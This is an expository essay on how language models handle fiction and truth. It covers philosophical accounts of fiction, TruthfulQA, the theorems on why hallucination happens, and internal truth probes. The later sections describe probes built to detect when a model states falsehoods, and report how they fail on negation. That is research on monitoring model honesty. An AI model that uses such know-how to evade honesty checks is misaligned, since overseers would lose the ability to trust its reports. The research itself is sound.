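Walton's account of fiction covers too much. He accepts that William Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* might count as fiction, because it is so vivid that readers can hardly help imagining the events. He regards the everyday distinction between fiction and non-fiction as rough and wants to replace it. His critics answer that an exciting history is still a history. A developer has good reason to side with them, because people can imagine a battle and also believe it took place. A developer who knows that a text should stir the imagination therefore still can't tell whether its author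 is claiming that it is true.

The philosopher Stacie Friend gives up the search for a strict definition and treats fiction and non-fiction as broad genres, with features that count for or against each. Invented material counts towards fiction and faithfulness to the facts towards non-fiction, but neither is decisive alone, and the author's intentions also count. The Roman historian Tacitus made up battle scenes, which was normal in the histories of his time but would count against a history today. A program that classified texts this way would need to know when and why someone wrote a text, as well as what it contains.

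### What is true in a story

David Lewis's account explains why the quiz contestant deserves the point. Her answer is short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street", which is true. The words on the page can't be all that makes such sentences true, because stories leave most things unsaid. Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, for example, but in the stories Holmes surely has one.

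*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) defines truth in a story using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A statement is true in a story if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, it is true in those that differ least from ours overall.

To apply the formula to Holmes, we first set aside every world in which the storyteller is making things up, including our own. In the remaining worlds, someone tells these same stories and knows they are true, so Holmes lives at 221B. We then keep only the worlds that otherwise differ least from ours. In those worlds, London is the capital of Britain and human beings have livers, because changing either fact would be a needless departure from our world. Holmes therefore has a liver. Its size varies among these worlds, so the stories leave open whether it was average.

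The phrase "told as known fact" deals with coincidences. If a real Victorian detective had, by chance, done everything that Holmes does, Doyle's stories would still be fiction. Lewis (1983) explains in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that Holmes's deeds might come true by accident, but the stories' claim to come from someone who knew about them would still be false.

The formula has trouble with "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that the killer was a snake that climbed a bell-rope. Many readers take the snake for a Russell's viper, but Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that this species is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. The closest worlds have vipers like ours, so the formula suggests that Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis pointed out that Conan Doyle never quite says Holmes was right, but most readers would be surprised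 to learn that he was wrong.

Lewis also gave a second version, which measures closeness from the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. If Doyle's readers believed that such snakes could climb ropes, then Holmes was right. But under this version, God exists in a typical Victorian novel, even one that never mentions religion, because nearly everyone in Victorian England openly believed in God. By the same reasoning, women would be inferior to men in many of these novels. Walton, who discusses two similar principles, concludes that they are only rules of thumb and that no single principle covers every case.

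Stories that contradict themselves need an extra rule. Doyle gave Watson only one war wound, but put it in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits all of this, so Lewis divides the stories into consistent parts and counts a statement as true in the stories if it is true in at least one part. By this rule, it is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. A model that combined the two correct answers by ordinary logic would produce the false statement that Watson had two wounds.

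### One sentence, several uses

Whether the Holmes sentence is fact or fiction therefore depends on how it is used. In one of Doyle's stories, it is part of a pretence. A quiz contestant can use the same words to assert something true about the stories. A guide who tells tourists that Holmes really lived there is mistaken or lying. Woods (2018), in *Truth in fiction*, denies that such sentences are ambiguous and holds that they are both true and false. Even on his view, anyone answering a question about Holmes has to work out whether it concerns the stories or the history of London.

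Labelling whole documents would not solve the problem. If a developer labelled the Holmes stories as fiction, the label would also cover Paddington Station, which is real. An encyclopaedia article labelled as non-fiction may include a plot summary that says where Holmes lived without repeating "in the stories" each time. An accurate label would have to record what the writer is doing with each sentence, and sometimes with each part of it, since a sentence can place the fictional Holmes on the real Baker Street.

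People, too, sometimes mistake fiction for fact. Doyle's readers probably had no opinion on whether swamp adders climb ropes until they read his story, and then they believed it because they trusted him. Lewis explains that an author and readers may have an understanding that the story will be true on general matters. Readers can then learn real facts from it, but they also pick up the author's mistakes.

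Some psychologists think that people handle make-believe by keeping a model of the imagined situation separate from their model of reality. This would explain why a theatregoer who sees a stabbing on stage does not call the police. But keeping two models may not be enough, since a sleepwalker can steer around the furniture while acting out a dream, and she is not playing make-believe. Other researchers therefore add that the person must recognise the imagined situation as imagined. Experiments on language models' activations could test whether they keep anything like this separation.

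### Stories on request

If a user asks for a new Holmes story and the model writes that Holmes came home to 221B on a wet Tuesday, the model is not lying, because the user asked for something to imagine. This holds whether or not the model has intentions. On Walton's account, the user's request can give the text its function. On Searle's account, a machine without intentions could not pretend, but it also could not intend to deceive.

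The model can still make mistakes in a story, and Searle's test helps identify them. An impossible route to Paddington is a mistake if the user wanted accurate geography. If the user then asks whether Holmes was a real person, "yes" is a mistake, even if it fits the story. If a lawyer asks for precedents and the model invents a court case, the case is a falsehood, not fiction, because the lawyer never agreed to imagine anything.

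### Is all chatbot output make-believe?

Mallory thinks that make-believe extends well beyond the stories that users request. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the program does not intend to communicate, does not follow social conventions, or lacks the right causal connections to what its words seem to be about. Yet people read the output as meaningful and learn from it. Mallory thinks it more likely that they are playing a game of make-believe, in which a fictional character speaks to them, than that they are all deluded.

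Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

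People can learn real facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory thinks people use chatbots the same way. In his view, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false because Siri is a character who speaks only within the make-believe. But the person who hears it can still learn when the film starts.

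The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has proposed a related account, in which a chatbot plays a role, usually that of a helpful assistant. He describes the model's behaviour, whereas Mallory is mostly concerned with what users imagine. On Shanahan's account, a model that gives a false answer might be playing an honest assistant with outdated information, or a deceiver.

A problem for these accounts is that users rely on a chatbot's answers as they would on assertions. Someone who reads that a film starts at eight and sets out for the cinema has done more than imagine it. Mallory can accept this, because in his view the information can be real even though the speaker is fictional. But then the make-believe does not excuse a wrong answer. If the film started at seven, the user has missed the beginning, and Searle's test would count the wrong time as a mistake, though not the fact that Siri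 doesn't exist. People need true answers to such questions whether or not the chatbot literally asserts them.

People also probably don't always imagine a speaker. Mallory applies his account even to pocket calculators, which he thinks people treat as if they were answering questions. But someone can surely read a sum off a calculator, or a temperature off a thermometer, without imagining a speaker.

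The account is more convincing for chatbots that people use for company. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, defend a version in which users imagine that the artificial agent has a life of its own, including things it does when they are not looking. But some users are not pretending. Mallory concedes that a person who argues with a Twitter bot without knowing it is a bot is simply mistaken. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss critics who fear that users will respond to chatbots as if they were real people and become emotionally dependent or easy to exploit. Mallory also limits his claim to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later systems might have intentions of their own.

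### Would it help to leave out the novels?

If stories and reports are so hard to separate, a developer might consider training a model without fiction. Roland and So compared training with and without it, using two copies of BERT, Google's 2018 model, which learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one copy on two billion words of Wikipedia. They trained the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from the website Smashwords, many of them romances, fantasies and thrillers. The training was otherwise the same.

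They then hid words one at a time in Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen. The Wikipedia-only model guessed 65% of them correctly, against 63% for the model that had also trained on novels. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia-only model guessed 54% correctly and the other model 66%. The average penalty on the novels was 2.38 for the Wikipedia-only model and 1.66 for the other, which means that the model trained on novels typically gave the right word about twice as much probability.

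Training on novels improved the model's predictions for a couple of dozen words, even on Wikipedia. Many were pronouns such as "you", "she" and "them", and others expressed thought or possibility, such as "know", "want" and "could". Roland and So conclude that the model had become better at keeping track of people through a text. It became worse at predicting proper names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words for which its predictions worsened most. This fits the difference between the two sources, since names in an encyclopaedia usually belong to real people whom other articles may also mention, while a novelist can give a character almost any name.

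Roland and So tested how well the two models predicted words, but not whether either could tell true statements from false ones. The small loss on Wikipedia may come from having less Wikipedia text rather than from fiction, because the novels replaced a quarter of that text. BERT is also a small, old model that fills in blanks, while today's assistants train on thousands of times more text and then go through post-training. The experiment suggests that a model trained without novels would be worse at dialogue and character, but it can't show whether that model would be more truthful.

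A model can make things up without having trained on novels. Roland and So had two models generate sentences, one trained on novels and the other only on Wikipedia. About half of the sentences from the model trained on novels contained dialogue, while the Wikipedia-only model wrote in the style of an encyclopaedia. One of its sentences gave exact dates in October and November 1902 for elections in British India to the Lok Sabha, a house of parliament that did not exist until 1952.

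## Can truth be learned from text alone?

The model that dated elections to the Lok Sabha half a century too early probably did not copy that claim from Wikipedia, but language models do copy many other false statements from what people write. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If the corpus often repeats the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, the model lowers its penalty by repeating it too.

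### Imitated errors

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is a likely continuation given the model's training text. Other false answers come from a failure to learn. When they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, an error it almost certainly didn't learn from people who believe it. A larger model that learns its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat popular errors more faithfully.

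To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. While writing the first 437, they tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw away any it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without this check. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. When they asked which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it presented the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his stories, as real rules.

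GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also counted answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21% of the model's answers and 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

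Keeping questions that GPT-3 got wrong was bound to lower its score, but the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to choose the questions, also did worse as they got larger. Odd wording might also have confused GPT-3, but when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up by Jason Wei and colleagues, who found that truthfulness falls as models grow but rises again beyond a certain size. Post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues. However, a high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence of truthfulness. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Many of the questions also assume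 something false, which makes "no" a good guess. The 2021 results still clearly show that models trained to imitate people also imitate their mistakes.

### A source of truths and a way to represent them

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes two problems and argues that the second would remain even if developers could remove popular errors from the corpus. The first, which it calls the truth source problem, is that a model receives no reliable supply of truths marked as true. Web pages contain mistakes and outdated claims, such as that Pluto is the ninth planet, and users may be wrong or try to mislead the model. The second, the truth representation problem, is that a model may have no internal way to represent a whole claim as something that can be true or false, as opposed to tokens that tend to occur together.

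To state facts reliably, a language model needs both accurate training text and the ability to represent the claims in it. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. Suppose someone trained one on two true sentences, "France's largest city is Paris" and "Italy's largest city is Rome". The words "city is" don't identify the country, so the model will name the wrong city half the time, even though both training sentences are true. A model that represented claims perfectly would still get dates wrong if it had learned them from the history in which every date is ten years late.

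The preprint claims that current models have the representation problem, and that this is why they make up statements that appear nowhere in their training data. Experiments on a model's activations can test whether it represents truth. But some linguists think a model could never learn from text alone what sentences mean, and so could never learn what would make them true.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

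Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A sentence also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across speakers. This too must connect to something outside language, for instance through a way to test whether the sentence is true in a model of the world. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a learner can't recover meaning from it, however large it is.

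In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. It handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply has followed similar messages before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

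Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants would give sensible advice, which suggests that text contains more usable information about sticks and bears than their story implies. But this doesn't refute their argument, which is about models trained only on text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets that label how sentences are related. Many current models also train on images, and post-training adds judgements about which answers are good.

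Plain text may contain some of what Bender and Koller think is missing. Java code on the web includes tests that list a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and a model might learn from these what the code does. They reply that the developer would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret such tests. It isn't obvious why the model couldn't learn that too, since interpreting the tests would help it predict the outputs.

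Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer the related argument that a model's words can't refer to things because its only input is strings of symbols. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

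Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with externalism, a view that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this view, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. He doesn't need to have met Peano or have accurate beliefs about him. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech, because their words refer to the same trees as the experts' words do.

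A model trained on Luke's sentence receives a name with the same history. If the model belongs to the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs. Membership might require an intention, perhaps an unconscious one, to use words as others use them. Ants don't have such an intention and children presumably do, but it is harder to tell whether language models do.

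The two papers are compatible because Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words relate to things at all. They could, even if the model had no way to find out how. If the externalists are right and models belong to the community, a grader who marks the sentence about Peano as false is correcting a real error. But when Luke uses the name, it also refers to Peano, and that doesn't help him discover his mistake.

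### Truthful kinds of writer

Luke could correct his mistake by reading more, if he could tell which writers to rely on. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to do this from unlabelled text. A corpus has many sources, such as the US public health agency CDC, which says that covid vaccines are safe, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which says that they can trigger cancer. No source is right about everything, but truthful sources may have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If so, a model could group them, work out from a text's opening whether its writer belongs to the group, and predict the rest of the text accordingly. Joshi and colleagues call the group's shared character a persona.

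If they are right, training a model to be truthful about one subject should make it more truthful about others. They finetuned Alpaca, an early assistant based on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic grader, even though learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, should not help with a question about climate. Finetuning on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Human judges were stricter but also saw a large rise after finetuning on true answers, from 32% to 58%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

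On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, however, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The model may therefore have learned partly to be truthful and partly how to answer TruthfulQA questions, for instance by saying "no" more often.

Joshi and colleagues then built a small arithmetic corpus to find out what the training data must contain. Each line names a writer and gives an equation. The operator in the equation has two readings, and the researchers randomly chose one as true. For example, if the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 on the true reading and 1 on the false one. Truthful writers used the true readings at least 80% of the time, and untruthful writers used them at most 20% of the time.

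In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on equations from seven writers, with four operators in total. Writers A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers then checked which reading of the fourth operator the model predicted for each of D, E, F and G.

In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The model extended this pattern to the other writers. It predicted that G, who had been truthful about three operators, would use the true reading of the fourth, and that D, who had been untruthful about three, would use the false one. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model's predictions then showed no clear pattern, and it predicted the false reading even for G, because the writer G most resembled was wrong about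 the fourth operator. Both versions contained the true reading of every operator, but only the first had a group of writers who were right about the same operators.

Real text seldom shows who wrote it as plainly as the text in the experiment did, and truthful writers often disagree. A false answer may also be easier to produce than a true one, whereas in the experiment both were equally easy. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say they don't know which features a real model uses to group writers.

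The design also has a limit that the researchers don't discuss. They chose the true readings at random, so they could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing the kind of data the model received. The model learned which writers go together, but the corpus did not show which group was truthful. In the Alpaca experiment, the finetuning answers supplied that information. Careful writers who agree with one another can also be wrong, as most geologists were about continental drift in 1950. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, which would make those geologists truthful.

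### How a marker for truth can form

Ravfogel and colleagues reduce the persona idea to the statistical assumption that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

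They looked for this pattern in a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would have that label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This is weaker support than it seems, because these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, if an article accurately reported that a union had called off a strike, the strike would be labelled "certain-false" even though the article contained no false statement.

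The clearer result comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences of four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". The two answers, here "Paris" and "British", are both correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and both random in the rest. A model that has memorised France's capital can use the first answer to predict whether the second will be correct.

Suppose ρ is 0.8. A model that ignores the first pair has to give "British" a probability of about 0.8 every time. A model that uses it can be almost certain of "British" after "France, Paris" and spread its probability evenly after "France, Rome". If there are many possible answers, this lowers the average penalty on the last token by

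−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which is 0.50 when ρ is 0.8. The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the sequences are true, and it disappears when all of them are.

The models first memorised which answer goes with each subject, and only later in training could a probe separate true sequences from false ones. The simplest version of the model shows how this can work. It compares the answer it has memorised for France with the one in the text. If they match, the two signals largely cancel, leaving the activations smaller overall. The transformer then rescales its activations to a standard size, which amplifies its prediction for Churchill. If the answers don't match, the leftover signals take up part of that standard size, so the prediction is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the rescaling, no linear formula could separate the two cases in this model.

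So a model can develop an internal marker for truth just by learning to predict, without anyone labelling statements as true or false. But in this experiment, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows its subject in the training data. For capital cities, that is usually the correct answer. If people repeat a myth more often than they correct it, the model could mark the myth as true and the correction as false. *Language Without Propositions* gives a possible example, the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains.

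### Errors from an error-free corpus

Kalai and colleagues show that a language model should still write some false statements even if its pretraining corpus contains none. They show this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. Half the items in the test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model trains on, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

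error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures calibration, as the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model writes them. If the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of all these statements up or down together would lower the model's penalty, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

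The proof deals separately with the two ways a model can fail the test: accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, so it writes each accepted error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test. If the valid statements it rejects make up 10% of the training distribution, a perfectly calibrated model must devote 10% of its own output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can make up very little of that 10%, because they are few and each has a low probability, so most of it consists of errors.

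The clearest application is to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model must either have read it or guess it by luck. Kalai and colleagues assume that the correct answers are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the corpus contains no mistakes. They call a question that the corpus answers exactly once a singleton. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of statements in the corpus.

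Imagine a corpus of 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so with a probability of at least 99% the model's error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a perfectly calibrated model, this is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only a million statements in the same proportions, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. For the larger corpus, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that would keep the error rate to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

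The model's errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. It may have memorised the birthdays of all the singletons, the people whose birthdays appear only once. Singletons help to estimate how often people with missing birthdays come up, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample are about people it mentions only once, then about a fifth of further statements will be about people it doesn't mention at all. The people who wrote the corpus mostly gave a date because they had looked it up or knew the person. A model that imitates them gives dates just as readily, but without the information they had.

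The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. The other 80 million statements in the example might be about 800,000 celebrities, with 100 mentions each. People mentioned only once would then make up 96% of the people in the corpus, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The theorem assumes that people are asked about in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them, so a user who asked only about obscure people would see more errors.

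Most facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has never read about a particular French village can still infer that its shops take euros. Kalai and colleagues say that mistakes in the corpus, or several ways of stating the same fact, would probably raise the error rate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reached a similar result without allowing for questions or for the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one form of the earlier paper's bound weakens as the corpus grows until it rules nothing out.

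The birthday theorem counts against the preprint's explanation of made-up claims. It applies to any method of learning from the corpus, even one that represents claims perfectly, so a false birthday is not evidence of a representation problem. But a model could have ruled out elections to the Lok Sabha in 1902 if it had learned when the parliament was founded and could use that fact.

The theorem does not make false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated by their measure, and pretraining would penalise it, because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text.

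## Do models carry an internal marker of truth?

A model that writes about elections to the Lok Sabha in 1902 may still have learned that the parliament did not exist until 1952. If it has, its activations for the false sentence might differ from those for a true one. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small transformers trained on artificial sequences can develop such a marker. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to look for one in models trained on ordinary text.

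### How to build a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements that are clearly true or false, about half of them false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". She runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one layer for the last word or the full stop. She uses the end of the sentence because activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so those for "Baghdad" can't depend on "China". Each recording is a list of numbers, x, with 4,096 entries in a typical model of seven billion weights.

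She then looks for a formula that turns x into a probability p that the statement is true:

p = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

θ · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient in θ. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ converts the result into p, a number between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts θ and b to lower a penalty, which is −ln p for each true statement and −ln(1 − p) for each false one. The language model does not change. Researchers call θ a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises p.

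Finally, she tests the probe on new statements. With thousands of coefficients, a probe trained on statements about cities could rely on a pattern that holds only for cities, so the test should include other subjects.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran this kind of test on 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They took most of the facts from tables and made false sentences by substituting a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe was a small neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns than the formula above. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

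At the best of five layers, it averaged 71% accuracy on Meta's open model OPT-6.7b and 83% on the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the company's next generation of open models. Guessing would give about 50%. Picking the best layer after seeing the results makes these figures slightly too high. On Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text covers cities better. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT itself a few labelled examples and asked whether a sentence was true, it scored 54%, little better than guessing.

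The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written. It labelled at most 64% of them correctly, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell raised the score a sentence needed to count as true. Some of these sentences were hard to label. Three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

The probe also gave "Harry Potter is real" a 0.2% probability of being true and "Harry Potter is fictional" a 93% probability, even though OPT assigned the false sentence about six times the probability as text. But both sentences are claims about the real world, so they don't show how the probe would rate a statement from within the novels, such as "Harry goes to school at Hogwarts."

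### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on labels needs someone who knows the answers to supply them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels, hoping it would work on questions that human graders could not judge. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

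Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers run the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record both sets of activations. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Training lowers the average of

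[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is there because a probe could satisfy the first by always answering 0.5. That answer gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, although its probabilities add up to 1.1. Neither term uses the right answer, so a probe that gave every truth 0 and every falsehood 1 would have the same loss as one that did the reverse. For scoring, Burns and colleagues read high values as either "true" or "false", whichever was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

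Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the unlabelled method missed a good deal of the available information. Some of the questions were not about facts in the usual sense, such as whether a film review was positive.

In one model, UnifiedQA, the probe seemed to find information that the model's answers did not show. When the researchers began the prompt with several questions followed by wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers hardly affected most of the other models, so they couldn't provide the same test.

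### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated both experiments on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

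A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it was previously right. The probes therefore responded to negation, but far too weakly. They may have detected mainly whether the things in a sentence belong together, as the earth, the sun and orbiting do. Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements was still only 53% to 60%.

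Contrast-consistent search did even worse, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. At the model's last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 97% and negated sentences one of 4%. These probabilities add up to about 100% and are close to the extremes, so the probe had nearly minimised its penalty by detecting negation. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that even if the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

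Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no consistency requirement could single out truth. For any property P, such as being widely believed, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is always 1. This is correct, but it doesn't quite fit the method, which compares a sentence with its negation. If a true sentence is not widely believed, neither it nor its negation is both true and widely believed. A probe for that combined property would give both a low score, and training would penalize it.

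A simpler form of the objection avoids this problem. People who accept a claim usually reject its negation, so a probe that detected only what most people believe would meet the requirement as well as one that detected the truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that probes trained on labelled statements have a similar weakness, because when researchers can confidently label a statement true or false, most people nearly always agree with the label. A probe might even learn to detect sentences that are true and contain no negation, which would explain the results above.

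### A direction shared between subjects

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to these failures with simpler data and larger models. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their data consisted of statements with fixed patterns, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also negated statements and joined pairs of claims with "and" or "or".

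They replaced the usual fitting procedure with a simpler one. The direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ is the average for false ones. They call the result a mass-mean probe. The usual procedure finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, which can tilt θ away from truth to avoid interference from another feature of the sentences.

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' activations, true and false statements formed separate groups. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was roughly the same for both. The smaller model may mainly have represented something that correlates with truth in one kind of statement and with falsehood in the other.

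They therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", were right about more than 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is strong evidence that probes learn more than the quirks of one subject.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. For plain sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, but for negated sentences the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, because texts often mention Paris and France together. A probe for likelihood should therefore fail on negated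 sentences. They trained one on text that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable, and it did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict.

Later work on short factual statements supports the basic finding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B to separate unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and finds the highest accuracy in the middle layers. Two linear probes did better than a small neural network, despite being simpler.

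### Does the model use it?

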